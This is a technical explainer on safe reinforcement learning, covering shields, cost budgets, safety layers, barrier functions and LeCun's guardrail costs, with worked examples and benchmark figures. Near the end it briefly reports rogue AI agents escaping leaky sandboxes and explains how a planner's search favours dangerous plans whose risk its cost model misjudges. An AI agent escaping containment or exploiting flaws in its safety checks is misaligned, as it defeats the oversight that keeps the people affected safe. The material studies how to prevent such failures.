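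Few systems have such a simple formula, but a program can find the same set by elimination. It starts with every state that is not a crash, removes the states where every action leads to a crash or to a removed state, and repeats until a pass removes nothing. At speed 3, the first pass removes $d = 0$ and $d = 1$, where even braking causes a crash. The second pass removes $d = 2$, because braking there leads to speed 2 with no free cells, which the first pass removed. The state with $d = 3$ remains after every pass.

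### From a safety condition to permitted actions

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a general procedure for building shields automatically. Its main example is a 100-litre hot-water tank. Each second, 1 to 2 litres flow in if the valve is open, and 0 to 1 litre flows out whether it is open or closed. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

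1. Engineers write the safety condition in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "at the next step". Software translates it into a safety automaton, a small machine that reads each observation and action and enters an error state when a run breaks the condition. The automaton remembers any history that the condition depends on, such as how long ago the valve changed.

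2. Engineers also write an abstract model of the environment, which specifies what the agent might observe after each action. With the valve open, for example, the water level can rise by anything from 0 to 2 litres in a second. The model must include everything the real tank can do, but it may include more.

3. Software combines the automaton and the model into a product game, in which each state pairs a state of one with a state of the other. An imagined opponent picks any observation that the model allows, and the agent replies with an action. The tank's game has 602 states.

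4. Software computes the winning region, the set of states from which the agent can avoid the error state forever. The elimination works as it did for the vehicle, except that a state now survives only if the agent has a suitable action for every observation the opponent could pick.

5. In each state, the shield permits exactly the actions that keep the game in the winning region.

The tank's shield keeps the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres. Once open, the valve must stay open for three seconds, which could add 6 litres if no water flows out. The shield also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, since a closed valve could let 3 litres drain away before it is allowed to open again. Both limits follow from the elimination in step 4; the engineers did not specify them.

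Alshiekh and colleagues prove two properties of these shields. First, as long as the environment behaves as the model allows, no run breaks the condition and the shield always leaves at least one action available, so programmers don't have to handle an empty mask separately. Second, the shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if some environment consistent with the model could then produce a violation. It can still block safe actions, because the real environment may be less dangerous than the model allows. If some water always flowed out of the tank, for example, opening the valve at 94 litres might be harmless, and blocking it would be a false prohibition.

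Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on two grid worlds, a simulated car, the Atari game Seaquest and the water tank. The car had to learn to drive around a block without hitting a wall. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed and learned faster. In Seaquest, the shield prevented every violation of two rules about when the submarine should surface, without changing the score. The shields for the car, the grid worlds and the tank each took two seconds or less to compute.

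### Acting before or after the policy

A shield can give the policy a list of permitted actions before it chooses, or check the chosen action and change it if necessary. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) divides the methods into three types. Masking restricts the choice in advance. Replacement swaps an unsafe action for a safe one, chosen at random or by a fixed fallback controller. Projection swaps an unsafe action for the closest safe one.

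Suppose that at $d = 3$ and $v = 2$, the vehicle's policy accelerates with probability 0.6, keeps its speed with probability 0.3 and brakes with probability 0.1. Every method reduces the probability of accelerating to zero, but the methods redistribute the 0.6 differently.

| Method | Accelerate | Keep speed | Brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Masking | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
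| Replacement, random safe action | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Replacement, always brake | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Projection | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Masking preserves the policy's ranking of the safe actions, but it has to identify those actions at every step. Replacement is easier to implement because it requires checking only one action and having one safe alternative. Projection changes the policy's choice least, but tends to pick actions at the edge of what is safe. For example, keeping the speed at 2 leaves the vehicle exactly enough room to stop. This is safe if the model is right, but leaves no margin if the brakes are weaker than modeled.

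A shield that acts after the policy chooses an action also works with a policy that has finished training. If the policy is still learning, engineers have to decide how to reward an action that the shield replaced. They can give the original action the reward that the replacement earned, but then the policy has no reason to stop proposing unsafe actions. They can instead penalize the original action, which discourages unsafe proposals but doesn't rule them out. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore keep the shield in place after training in both cases.

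Krasowski and colleagues compared the three types using five learning algorithms on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) in two dimensions. All three types kept the agents safe. Replacement performed best on average, and penalising the agent whenever the shield intervened improved performance further.

The result may not carry over to other tasks. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' grid worlds, where a robot had to avoid a moving opponent, agents trained with penalties settled on a suboptimal path. The only agent that found the best path trained without penalties and gave the shield a ranked list of three actions, and the shield chose the highest-ranked safe one. A safe fallback may also be more useful for keeping a pendulum upright than for reaching a distant goal, because an agent that always falls back on stopping makes no progress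 toward the goal.

### Planning around the corrections

A planner that doesn't account for its shield can choose a route that the shield will block partway through. A similar error occurs in MuZero's search when an illegal follow-up makes a legal move look good.

In *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) include the shield's corrections in the planning. Dyna-Q keeps a table of action values and updates it from real experience and from steps simulated with a model. Their method first checks whether the agent's preferred actions would be safe for the next $N$ steps. If not, it copies the table's values for nearby states and runs more simulated steps there. Whenever a simulated action is unsafe, it substitutes the shield's correction, so the copied values reflect what the agent will be able to do. The agent then picks an action using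 the updated copy, and the shield checks that action again before the agent carries it out.

Jin and colleagues trained an agent on a small grid, then blocked its usual route with new obstacles. The unshielded agent hit an obstacle. A shield that replaced unsafe actions with stopping kept the agent safe, but it never reached the goal. The predictive shield with $N = 0$ left the agent in a loop. With $N = 1$, the agent found a route around the obstacles, and its paths averaged 6.2% longer than the shortest possible over six starting cells. Raising $N$ to 2 reduced the excess to 4.6% but increased computing time per step from 1.15 to 1.76 seconds.

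In a second grid, a gate on the usual route stayed closed until the third time step. The simple shield did best, because the agent waited at the gate and went through as soon as it opened. The agent using the predictive shield with $N = 1$ took 5.8% more steps than necessary, while an agent retrained in the new grid took 35.4% more. Jin and colleagues point out that waiting would have been a poor strategy if the gate had opened much later.

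The shield's final check keeps the agent safe even when the planning is poor, so the prediction affects only performance. Good performance would be much harder if the obstacles moved. An obstacle that moves one cell per step could be in any of 25 cells by the third step, which is more than half of either grid. A shield that had to rule out every possible collision would leave the agent few routes.

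### Shields that allow some risk

When the environment is partly random, a shield that permits no risk may block almost every action. For example, an agent on a slippery floor might have to avoid every tile from which a series of slips could lead to a fall. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) notes that accepting small risks early on can make exploration more efficient and may even limit risk in the long run. In its tests on Pac-Man and warehouse robots, shielded agents had fewer safety violations and performed better than unshielded ones.

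A probabilistic shield blocks an action when its risk exceeds a threshold. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of action $a$ in state $s$ as

$$\text{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\; p_{\min}(s'),$$

where $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability of reaching state $s'$ and $p_{\min}(s')$ is the lowest probability of a later violation that any policy could achieve from there. The shield permits actions with a risk of at most $\delta$. If no action qualifies, it permits the least risky ones, so the risk can exceed the threshold in such states.

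Pranger and Könighofer tested their software on two environments based on MiniGrid, a set of grid worlds. In the first, an agent crossed tiles beside lava with a 10% chance of slipping, and the shield's threshold was either 0.01 or 0.001. With either threshold, the shielded agent earned high reward early in training and fell into the lava only a few times. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training. In the second environment, the agent had to avoid a patrolling adversary, and the shield allowed no risk. The shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded one never learned to avoid capture. Each result is an average of five runs. The software generated the safety model from the environment itself, so the tests do not show what happens when the model is wrong.

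Pranger and Könighofer state that the shield provably enforces the chosen threshold. But a positive threshold applies to each decision separately, not to the whole run. Suppose a robot can repeatedly choose between a safe route and a shortcut with a 1% chance of a fall. Each shortcut has a risk of 0.01, because the formula assumes that the robot will behave as safely as possible afterwards. A shield with a threshold of 0.01 therefore permits every shortcut. After 100 of them, the probability of at least one fall is

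$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%.$$

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of standard probabilistic shields and proves that part of the problem is unavoidable. For any limit on total risk strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments where no shield can both keep every policy within the limit and leave every safe policy unrestricted.

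Their proof uses an environment that sends the agent to one of two rooms, each with a safe action and a fatal one. Suppose the chance of each room is 50% and the limit on total risk is also 50%. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one room is within the limit, but under a policy that takes it in both, the agent always dies. When the agent chooses the fatal action in the first room, the shield cannot determine what the policy would have done in the second. Blocking the action may interfere with a policy that is within the limit, but permitting the fatal action in both rooms means some policies will exceed it.

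A shield can still enforce the limit by deciding in advance where to permit the risk, for example only in the first room. Heck and colleagues build such shields from logs of the agent's past choices, adding each choice to the permitted set only if the total risk stays within the limit. They can also build one while the agent is running, but can update it only after an episode ends. Otherwise, the shield could permit the fatal action in whichever room the agent entered, and the total risk would be 100%.

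The table compares several shields in simulation, each used with an agent that ignored safety and a 20% limit on total risk. In each pair, the first figure is the probability of reaching a bad state and the second is the share of the agent's choices that the shield permitted.

| Environment | No shield: risk | No risk allowed | Fixed allowance per action | Built from logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management | 47.9% | 0%, 77.1% | 47.9%, 100% | 9.7%, 90.8% |
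| Drone delivery, small | 24.0% | 0%, 20.7% | 24.0%, 100% | 20.0%, 65.6% |
| Drone delivery, large | 91.2% | 0%, 16.0% | 13.9%, 91.5% | 20.0%, 74.3% |

The shield with a fixed allowance per action had no effect in the first two environments. In power management, it let the agent run a 47.9% risk even when Heck and colleagues lowered the limit to 1%. It worked well in the large drone environment, where it permitted more choices than the shield built from logs, at a lower risk. But it doesn't guarantee that the risk stays within the limit, so an engineer would have to calculate the risk for each policy to know which outcome to expect. The shield built from logs stayed within the limit in every environment, and usually permitted far more choices than a shield that allowed no risk.

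### What the guarantee requires

For a shield that allows no risk, the guarantee can be stated exactly. Let $F_{\text{real}}(s,a)$ be the set of states that can really follow action $a$ in state $s$, and let $F_{\text{model}}(s,a)$ be the set that the safety model allows. If a run starts in the winning region and

$$F_{\text{real}}(s,a) \subseteq F_{\text{model}}(s,a)$$

for every state in the region and every action the shield permits there, then the run never breaks the safety condition. Each permitted action keeps the system in the winning region for every outcome in the model, and the real outcome is one of them. The next state is therefore in the region too, so the shield again has a safe action to permit.

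The argument does not depend on the policy, so an untrained network is as safe behind the shield as a good one, and so is a planner whose learned model is full of errors. In the terms used earlier, such a shield can have false prohibitions but no false permissions.

The guarantee fails if the model leaves out something that can happen. Suppose that on ice, braking works only on every second step. At $d = 3$ and $v = 2$, the shield lets the vehicle keep its speed, which leaves one free cell. If the next attempt to brake has no effect, the vehicle moves two cells and crashes, even though the shield correctly enforced the condition for a road without ice.

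The shield also has to know the current state, and the safety condition has to describe what people want to prevent. Sometimes no shield can meet the obvious condition. For example, no policy can rule out every collision, because another driver can hit a stationary car. Krasowski and colleagues note that engineers often settle for legal safety, which doesn't count unavoidable violations caused by others.

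### How small a safety model can be

A safety model can be far smaller than a full model of the environment because it can leave out everything that does not affect safety. Writing an accurate one therefore should not require the complete knowledge that learning was meant to replace. With 100 possible distances and 10 speeds, the vehicle's safety model has 1,000 states. A full model that also recorded 20 independent yes-or-no facts, such as whether each of 20 parcels was on board, would have about a billion. The full model would also need to predict rewards, which the safety model can ignore.

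Alshiekh and colleagues' experiments support this reply. Their simulated car moves around a 480 × 480 pixel area, but the shield needs data only on which sides of the car are within 60 pixels of a wall. In Seaquest, the agent learns from screen images, while the shield uses only the submarine's depth, its oxygen supply and the number of divers it has collected.

But the Seaquest shield reads those three values directly from the simulator. A robot with only a camera would have to estimate them from images, probably with another neural network, and the guarantee would then depend on that network's accuracy. A small model is easier to write and check, but the shield still needs a way to determine the system's current state.

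Other studies provide less support for relying on a small safety model. Jin and colleagues' safety model keeps every state of the environment and omits only the probabilities and rewards. Heck and colleagues assume complete knowledge of the environment, including its probabilities, and leave smaller models to future work. Pranger and Könighofer say that a safety model can be much smaller than the full one, but that deriving it can take considerable effort and expertise. Their software also must list every state of the safety model, which limits it to small problems.

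A smaller model can also make the shield more restrictive. If the vehicle's model leaves out the state of the road, the shield must allow for ice at all times. In the worst case, braking attempts alternate between failing and working, starting with a failure, so stopping from speed $v$ takes $v^2$ cells. At speed 4, the shield therefore requires 16 free cells even on a dry road, where 6 would be enough. Adding one variable for ice would double the number of states to 2,000 and remove this extra restriction on dry roads, but the vehicle would need a reliable way to detect ice.

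### Noticing that the model no longer fits

Engineers can also check the model while the system runs. In Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, an observation that the model rules out counts as a win for the agent, because the shield only has to work in environments that match the model. After that, the shield permits every action because all of them count as safe. A real system therefore needs a separate response to such observations.

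Krasowski and colleagues list two methods by Fulton and Platzer, from 2018 and 2019, that use a theorem prover to establish which actions are safe and mask out the rest. The test case was adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car a safe distance from the one in front. A runtime check compares each observed change with what the model allows. As long as the observations fit the model, the proof applies and the agent chooses only among actions proven safe. When the 2018 method detects a mismatch, the agent stops trying to drive efficiently and tries to return to conditions that the model covers. The original proof does not guarantee that it will succeed.

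The warning comes in time only if enough room is left. Suppose the vehicle tries to brake on ice with $d = 6$ and $v = 2$. The model predicts a speed of 1 and five free cells, but the vehicle is still moving at speed 2 and has only four free cells left. The check detects the mismatch, and the vehicle can stop within the next two cells. With only one free cell at the start, the first failed attempt to brake would cause both the mismatch and the crash.

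If the first sign of ice is a failed attempt to brake, the vehicle needs $v^2$ free cells to stop, the same distance it would need with a model built for ice. The check allows a smaller margin only if the mismatch shows up earlier, for instance when the vehicle brakes lightly on an open road.

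## Cost budgets and layers that correct actions

A shield needs a safety model that someone has written. If nobody can write one, engineers can often still measure harm as it happens, for example by counting collisions, and give the agent a budget for it. They can also leave the policy as it is and correct each action just before the machine carries it out.

### A budget for expected cost

A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost function $c(s,a) \ge 0$ and a budget $d$ to the usual definition. The agent looks for the policy that solves

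$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma_c^t\, c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d,$$

where $\gamma_c$ discounts later costs. Call the first expectation $J_R$ and the second $J_C$. The usual way to solve the problem is the Lagrangian method, which turns the constraint into a penalty with an adjustable weight $\lambda$:

$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big).$$

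The weight determines how heavily cost is penalized. Training alternates between improving the policy at the current weight and adjusting the weight, which goes up when the agent exceeds the budget and down when it stays below.

Suppose a delivery robot has a fast route with a return of 10 and a cost of 4, and a slow route with a return of 6 and no cost. The budget is 1. The fast route is better as long as $\lambda$ is below 1. If each update adds $0.1 \times (\text{cost} - 1)$ to $\lambda$, starting from 0, four updates on the fast route raise it to 1.2. The robot then switches to the slow route, and three updates later $\lambda$ has fallen to 0.9, so it switches back. From then on it takes the fast route in one update out of four, so its average cost is 1, which equals the budget.

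Some versions of the method damp this known oscillation, but the best policy for this problem also mixes the routes. A robot that takes the fast route on a quarter of its trips has an expected cost of 1 and an expected return of 7, while a robot that always takes the slow route has a return of only 6. The optimal policy therefore incurs a cost of 4 on a quarter of its trips by design.

### Two policies with the same mean cost

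Suppose one policy has the robot scrape a wall lightly on every trip, for a cost of 1. Another has it crash on one trip in 100, for a cost of 100, and touch nothing on the other 99. Both have a mean cost of 1 per trip, so both meet a budget of 1. A hard constraint against contact would rule out both.

The exception is a budget of $d = 0$, which does amount to a hard constraint because costs that are never negative can average zero only if they are practically always zero. This budget is hard to meet because an agent can only estimate its expected cost, and the estimate can miss rare crashes. The second policy, for example, has a 37% chance of completing 100 trips without one. The Lagrangian method also raises its penalty only after costs have occurred, so it needs some violations to learn from.

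### Planning under a cost limit in a learned model

An agent with a learned model can commit some of those violations in the model's simulations instead of the real environment. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) added two outputs to DreamerV3, one that predicts the cost of each step and one that estimates future costs.

One version of SafeDreamer plans before every action. It samples 500 sequences of 15 actions, runs them through the learned model and excludes those whose predicted cost, scaled up to a whole episode, exceeds the budget. It then samples again around the most rewarding of the remaining sequences, for a total of six rounds, and carries out the first action of the resulting plan. If too few sequences meet the budget, it selects from all of them by lowest predicted cost. The agent therefore acts even when the model predicts that every sampled sequence will exceed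 the budget. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, recommends that evaluations report what a planner does in this case.

For tasks with camera input, Huang and colleagues set the budget at 2.0 instead of zero. The learned cost model predicts small positive costs even in completely safe states, so a budget of zero might rule out every sequence. In an episode of 1,000 steps, a budget of 2.0 means the predicted cost of a 15-step sequence must stay below 0.03. A sequence that is certain to cause a collision, which has a cost of 1, fails this test, but one with a 2% chance of a collision passes.

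A second version trains its policy on imagined trajectories with a Lagrangian penalty and does not search before it acts. Huang and colleagues report most of their figures for this version. On five camera-based tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a benchmark in which simulated robots move among obstacles, it earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier model-based system, at 94.3% lower cost. On a simulated racing circuit, its cost per episode was 0.43 and its return was 25.3, compared with 56.36 and 32.2 for DreamerV3, which ignores costs. In the driving simulator MetaDrive, it reached its destination on all ten test trips with an average cost of 2.2. Each step in which the car collides or leaves the road adds 1 to the cost, so the car did one or the other on about two steps per trip. Huang and colleagues describe their results as nearly zero cost, which is fair for a budget, but under a hard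 constraint those steps would be failures.

A fixed budget for planning is also hard to choose. Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025), in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, found that low thresholds kept the agent from exploring, while higher ones sharply increased violations. Their agent, SPOWL, instead compares plans with its own policy. It plans three steps ahead and adds a learned estimate of what follows. A plan qualifies if its predicted reward is at least the average for sequences sampled from the policy and its predicted cost is at most their average. SPOWL then carries out the planned action only if it rates that action no worse than the policy's choice on both reward and cost. Because the cost limit depends on the policy, high-cost plans can still qualify when the policy itself has a high cost.

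The table gives the average return and cost per episode after 5 million training steps. TD-MPC2 is a planning agent that ignores cost.

| Task | SPOWL: return, cost | SafeDreamer: return, cost | TD-MPC2: return, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple robot, reach goals | 26.9, 1.5 | 12.0, 10.3 | 27.5, 52.3 |
| Same, with more obstacles | 13.7, 4.8 | 5.2, 0 | 27.4, 179.0 |
| Simple robot, press buttons | 10.0, 5.4 | 0.1, 0.3 | 33.4, 103.3 |
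| Car, reach goals | 31.3, 1.0 | 6.6, 0 | 34.8, 51.2 |
| Four-legged robot "Doggo", reach goals | 19.0, 0.3 | 1.1, 0 | 27.9, 72.6 |

SPOWL cut the cost by more than 90% in every row, but never to zero. SafeDreamer reached zero in three rows, but with much lower returns than SPOWL. Its return with Doggo was only 1.1, which suggests that the robot avoided collisions by hardly moving. The comparison may be unfair to SafeDreamer, because Latyshev and colleagues gave it distance and body-sensor readings, whereas most of its published results use images.

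These figures exclude the cost incurred during training. In the first task, SPOWL's training cost averaged 0.0133 per step, or about 66,000 over 5 million steps. Latyshev and colleagues acknowledge that early training can violate the constraints and that applications with strict limits would need this to change.

### A bitrate target for MuZero

Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues (2022) applied MuZero to a task with a cost limit in *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*. Their agent controls libvpx, a widely used open-source encoder for the VP9 video format. For each frame, the agent picks a number from 0 to 255 that sets how coarsely the encoder compresses it, with lower numbers preserving more detail but using more bits. The agent has to make the whole video look as good as possible while keeping its bitrate at or below a target, so bits used on a quiet opening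 are not available for a busy ending.

The Lagrangian method did badly here. Some videos are much harder than others to fit within a given bitrate, so no single penalty weight suits them all. Mandhane and colleagues replaced the penalty with a contest between the agent and its own past results. For every pair of a training video and a target, they keep a moving average of the picture quality and of the overshoot, the amount by which the bitrate exceeded the target. A new attempt earns +1 if it beats the record and −1 if it does worse:

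- If both the new attempt and the average are within the target, the higher picture quality wins.
- Otherwise the smaller overshoot wins, and any bitrate within the target counts as zero overshoot.

If the average for a video is within the target and the new attempt exceeds the target by 1 kilobit per second, the agent gets −1, however good the picture. If the average overshoot is 20 and the new attempt overshoots by 10, the agent gets +1, although the video is still too large. The record improves along with the agent, so the same result eventually stops earning a reward. This gives bitrate priority over quality without any weight to tune. However, the agent has to encode every pair of video and target several times before its record is useful, and there were 20,000 training videos with five possible targets each.

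Mandhane and colleagues also trained the network to predict picture quality and bits used, and found these extra predictions crucial for the search. MuZero's usual targets apparently did not teach the model enough about the encoder when the return was only +1 or −1 at the end of a video.

In the test, the agents encoded 3,062 five-second clips at nine targets each. They chose each frame's setting with the policy network alone, because tree search would have been too slow. The base agent needed 4.72% fewer bits than libvpx's controller for the same picture quality. An augmented version, which is also rewarded for saving bits when it cannot improve the picture, needed 6.28% fewer.

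| Controller | Over the target | Over by more than 5% | Within 5% of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| libvpx | 64.00% | 6.13% | 71.34% |
| MuZero, self-competition | 20.34% | 2.04% | 84.14% |
| MuZero, augmented | 16.10% | 2.25% | 70.12% |
| MuZero, Lagrangian | 25.83% | 25.49% | 0.68% |

The Lagrangian agent almost never came close to the target, either overshooting by a lot or leaving much of the allowance unused. Self-competition worked far better, but the agent still missed the target on one video in five. Mandhane and colleagues note that small overshoots are acceptable in practice, so this is tolerable for this application. Someone who needed a strict limit could measure the finished file and, if it was too large, encode the video again at a lower target. That check would be exact and need no learning, but it works only because a bad encoding can be thrown away.

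### The nearest action that satisfies a limit

*Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) rejects limits on expected cost for machines such as data centres, which cannot be run again after overheating. It instead requires every state the agent visits to be within bounds. To meet this requirement, a safety layer applies a final computation that changes the policy's action as little as possible. In Krasowski and colleagues' classification, this is a projection method.

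The layer works with a measurable quantity, such as a temperature, that has to stay at or below $C$. It predicts the next value as $g \cdot a + c$, where $a$ is the action, a list of numbers such as fan speeds, $c$ is the current value, and $g$ gives the effect of each part of the action. If the policy proposes $a_0$, the layer solves

$$\min_a\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert a - a_0 \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad g \cdot a + c \le C.$$

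If $a_0$ already satisfies the inequality, it is the answer. If it does not, the nearest permitted action lies on the boundary, where $g \cdot a + c = C$. The boundary is flat, and the shortest way to a flat surface is at right angles to it, which is the direction of $g$. The answer therefore has the form $a^* = a_0 - \lambda g$. Putting this into the boundary equation gives $g \cdot a_0 - \lambda\, g \cdot g + c = C$, and solving for $\lambda$ covers both cases:

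$$\lambda = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{g \cdot a_0 + c - C}{g \cdot g}\right), \qquad a^* = a_0 - \lambda g.$$

If the proposed action is $(0.8, 0.3)$, with $g = (1, 0)$, $c = 0.5$ and $C = 1$, the predicted value is $0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3$, which exceeds the limit by 0.3. Since $g \cdot g = 1$, $\lambda = 0.3$. The corrected action is $(0.5, 0.3)$, whose predicted value is exactly 1. The second component stays the same because it doesn't affect the predicted value.

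With several limits, the layer computes a $\lambda$ for each and applies only the largest correction. Dalal and colleagues assume that no more than one limit is active at a time, which is reasonable when each limit is the distance to a different obstacle. If a second limit required the second component to be at most 0.2, the layer would still return $(0.5, 0.3)$, which violates that limit. A general solver for quadratic programs handles such cases but takes more computation.

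Dalal and colleagues trained a small network with ten hidden units to compute $g$ from the current state, using data from 1,000 episodes of random actions. They tested the layer on four simulated tasks, two with a ball that had to stay inside a region and two with a spaceship that had to avoid walls. Over ten runs of each task, agents with the safety layer never broke a limit, and they learned faster than agents without it. Agents that instead lost reward for going near a boundary kept breaking the limits in all four tasks, at every setting tried.

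Three conditions helped. The layer kept the ball between 0.1 and 0.9, which left a margin inside the real boundaries at 0 and 1. The systems responded quickly, so one step's correction was nearly always enough. A one-step check would not be enough for the vehicle in the previous section. The count of zero excluded the earlier random episodes that supplied the training data. Those episodes ended whenever the ball or ship crossed a boundary.

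### When the learned effect is wrong

Suppose that in the example the true effect is $g = (1.4, 0)$. The layer, which still uses $(1, 0)$, returns $(0.5, 0.3)$ as before. The real value is then

$$1.4 \times 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.2,$$

and the limit of 1 is broken. The layer has made no mistake in its own calculation. It found the nearest action that satisfies the inequality it was given, and the inequality was wrong.

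A margin can compensate for the error. If the engineers had set $C$ to 0.857, the layer would have returned a first component of 0.357, giving a real value of 1. But choosing that margin requires a bound on how wrong $g$ can be, and the average prediction error on a test set is not such a bound. The average can even be misleading. Dalal and colleagues found that when they collected the training data by repeating one random action throughout each episode, the network predicted more accurately but the safety layer worked less well. They attributed this to the data being less exploratory.

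### Barrier functions

A control barrier function extends the one-step correction so that it protects later steps as well. It is a function $h(s)$ that is at least zero in the states from which the system can stay safe, and negative elsewhere. The controller may choose only actions for which

$$h(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\alpha)\, h(s_t), \qquad 0 < \alpha \le 1.$$

If $h$ starts at or above zero, it can never become negative, because each value is at least a fixed fraction of the one before. The number $\alpha$ sets how fast the system may approach the edge of the safe region.

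The vehicle's stopping rule gives an example. With $d$ free cells and speed $v$, let

$$h = d - \frac{v(v-1)}{2},$$

which is the number of free cells left over after a full stop. At $d = 9$ and $v = 2$, $h$ is 8. Accelerating reduces it to 3, keeping the speed reduces it to 6, and braking leaves it at 8. With $\alpha = 1$ the condition requires only that $h$ stay at or above zero, so it allows all three, just as the shield would. With $\alpha = 0.5$ it requires at least 4 and blocks the acceleration. At $d = 3$ and $v = 2$, where the shield let the vehicle keep its speed with no room to spare, $\alpha = 0.5$ permits only braking.

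Engineers mostly use barrier functions for machines with continuous motion. If the state changes at the rate $f(s) + B(s)\,a$, the corresponding condition is

$$\nabla h(s) \cdot \big(f(s) + B(s)\,a\big) \ge -\alpha\, h(s).$$

For a given state, this is a linear inequality in $a$, so the same projection as in the safety layer finds the nearest permitted action. Dalal and colleagues' layer derives its inequality from a limit on the next value of a measured quantity, while the inequality from a barrier function also depends on what the machine can still do afterwards.

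The guarantee requires that, in every safe state, the machine can take some action that satisfies the condition. Finding a function $h$ for which this is true can be hard. The functions $f$ and $B$ also have to describe the real machine, or the engineers need a bound on the error that they can build into the condition. A learned $B$ that is too small could cause the same failure as the wrong $g$ above.

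### Limits on an action and limits on its consequences

Some limits concern only the action. A valve can open between 0% and 100%, or three machines may have to share 100 kilowatts. Designers can build such limits into the network so that they hold whatever its parameters are. A sigmoid function, whose output always lies between 0 and 1, can set the valve's opening. A softmax multiplied by 100 divides the power into shares that always add up to 100 kilowatts.

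The same idea works for any closed region with flat sides and known corners. The network outputs a softmax weight for each corner, and the action is the weighted average of the corners, which always lies inside the region. If two components must be non-negative and add up to at most 1, the corners are $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 give the action $(0.5, 0.3)$. The number of corners grows quickly, though. With a lower and an upper bound on each of twenty components, the region has more than a million corners.

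For larger problems, the network can end in a layer that solves an optimisation problem. Dalal and colleagues cite two earlier systems of this kind. OptNet solves quadratic programs inside a network, and OptLayer used OptNet to keep a robot arm within physical limits that its designers wrote by hand.

Apart from rounding errors, these guarantees hold without depending on training or on any prediction. But they cover only limits that can be checked from the action and the current state, such as "open the valve by at most 60%." "Keep the tank below 80 degrees" limits a consequence of the action, so to enforce it the system has to predict how the valve will affect the temperature.

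The two kinds of limit can look identical in a program. The inequality $g \cdot a + c \le C$ might limit the current that two pumps draw, with $g$ and $c$ fixed by the wiring, or it might limit the temperature of a room, with $g$ estimated from data. The safety layer enforces both with the same formula. This keeps the actual current within its limit, but for the room it ensures only that the temperature predicted by the model stays within the limit.

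### LeCun's guardrail costs

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and now chairs the start-up AMI Labs, wants to build AI systems around consequences. In the design that LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, presented at Harvard, and again in a lecture at Brown University in April 2026, the system does not produce its actions directly from a trained policy. It searches for them while it runs. A learned world model predicts the outcome of each proposed sequence of actions, and the system picks the sequence that best achieves its task subject to guardrails. In the words of LeCun (2026), "Guardrail objectives implement safety constraints". One way to write this is

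$$\min_{a_1,\dots,a_H}\; C_{\text{task}}(\hat s_1,\dots,\hat s_H) + \sum_i w_i\, G_i(\hat s_1,\dots,\hat s_H),$$

where $\hat s_1,\dots,\hat s_H$ are the predicted states, $C_{\text{task}}$ measures how far the task is from completion, and each $G_i$ is a guardrail cost with weight $w_i$.

In this form the guardrails are soft. The system prefers a plan that reduces the task cost by 10 even if it adds 5 in guardrail costs. The guardrails become hard if the search discards every sequence with any $G_i$ above zero, but the system then needs a safe fallback for when no sequences are left.

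LeCun claims that this design makes AI controllable. In his 2024 lecture, he promised systems that are "steerable and safe", and The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* quotes AMI Labs as aiming for systems that are "controllable and safe". Brown University (2026) reports his view that models of the world are crucial for safe and meaningful action. The argument has some force because a language model trained to refuse harmful requests may fail on a prompt unlike any in its training, whereas a guardrail applies to every plan the search considers. Engineers can also add or change a guardrail without retraining a policy.

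LeCun's latest statements concern a different kind of barrier, the sandbox, which is a closed environment in which companies test AI agents. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), an interview with him, appeared in Fortune on 1 October 2026. According to *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026), he told Fortune that the recent incidents with rogue AI agents came from leaky sandboxes. This explanation concerns a constraint outside the agent, so it gives little indication of whether guardrails inside an agent would have held.

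The main objection to guardrails is that they apply to predicted states, and both the prediction and the cost can be wrong. On an icy road, a world model may predict that the car will stop when it will not, and then even a perfect cost function gives the plan a good score. Or the model may correctly predict that the car will hit a cyclist, but the cost function, trained on collisions between cars, assigns no cost to the collision.

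As with false permissions, search makes such errors worse because it favours plans whose danger the system has underestimated. Suppose a planner considers 500 sequences, of which 100 use a dangerous shortcut that earns more reward than any safe route. If the cost model misses the danger in 1% of such sequences, independently, there is about a 63% chance that it rates at least one of the 100 as safe. A planner that picks the highest-scoring sequence would then choose a dangerous one. In practice, errors for similar sequences tend to be correlated, so the planner would fail in fewer situations, but in those, nearly every dangerous sequence would look safe.

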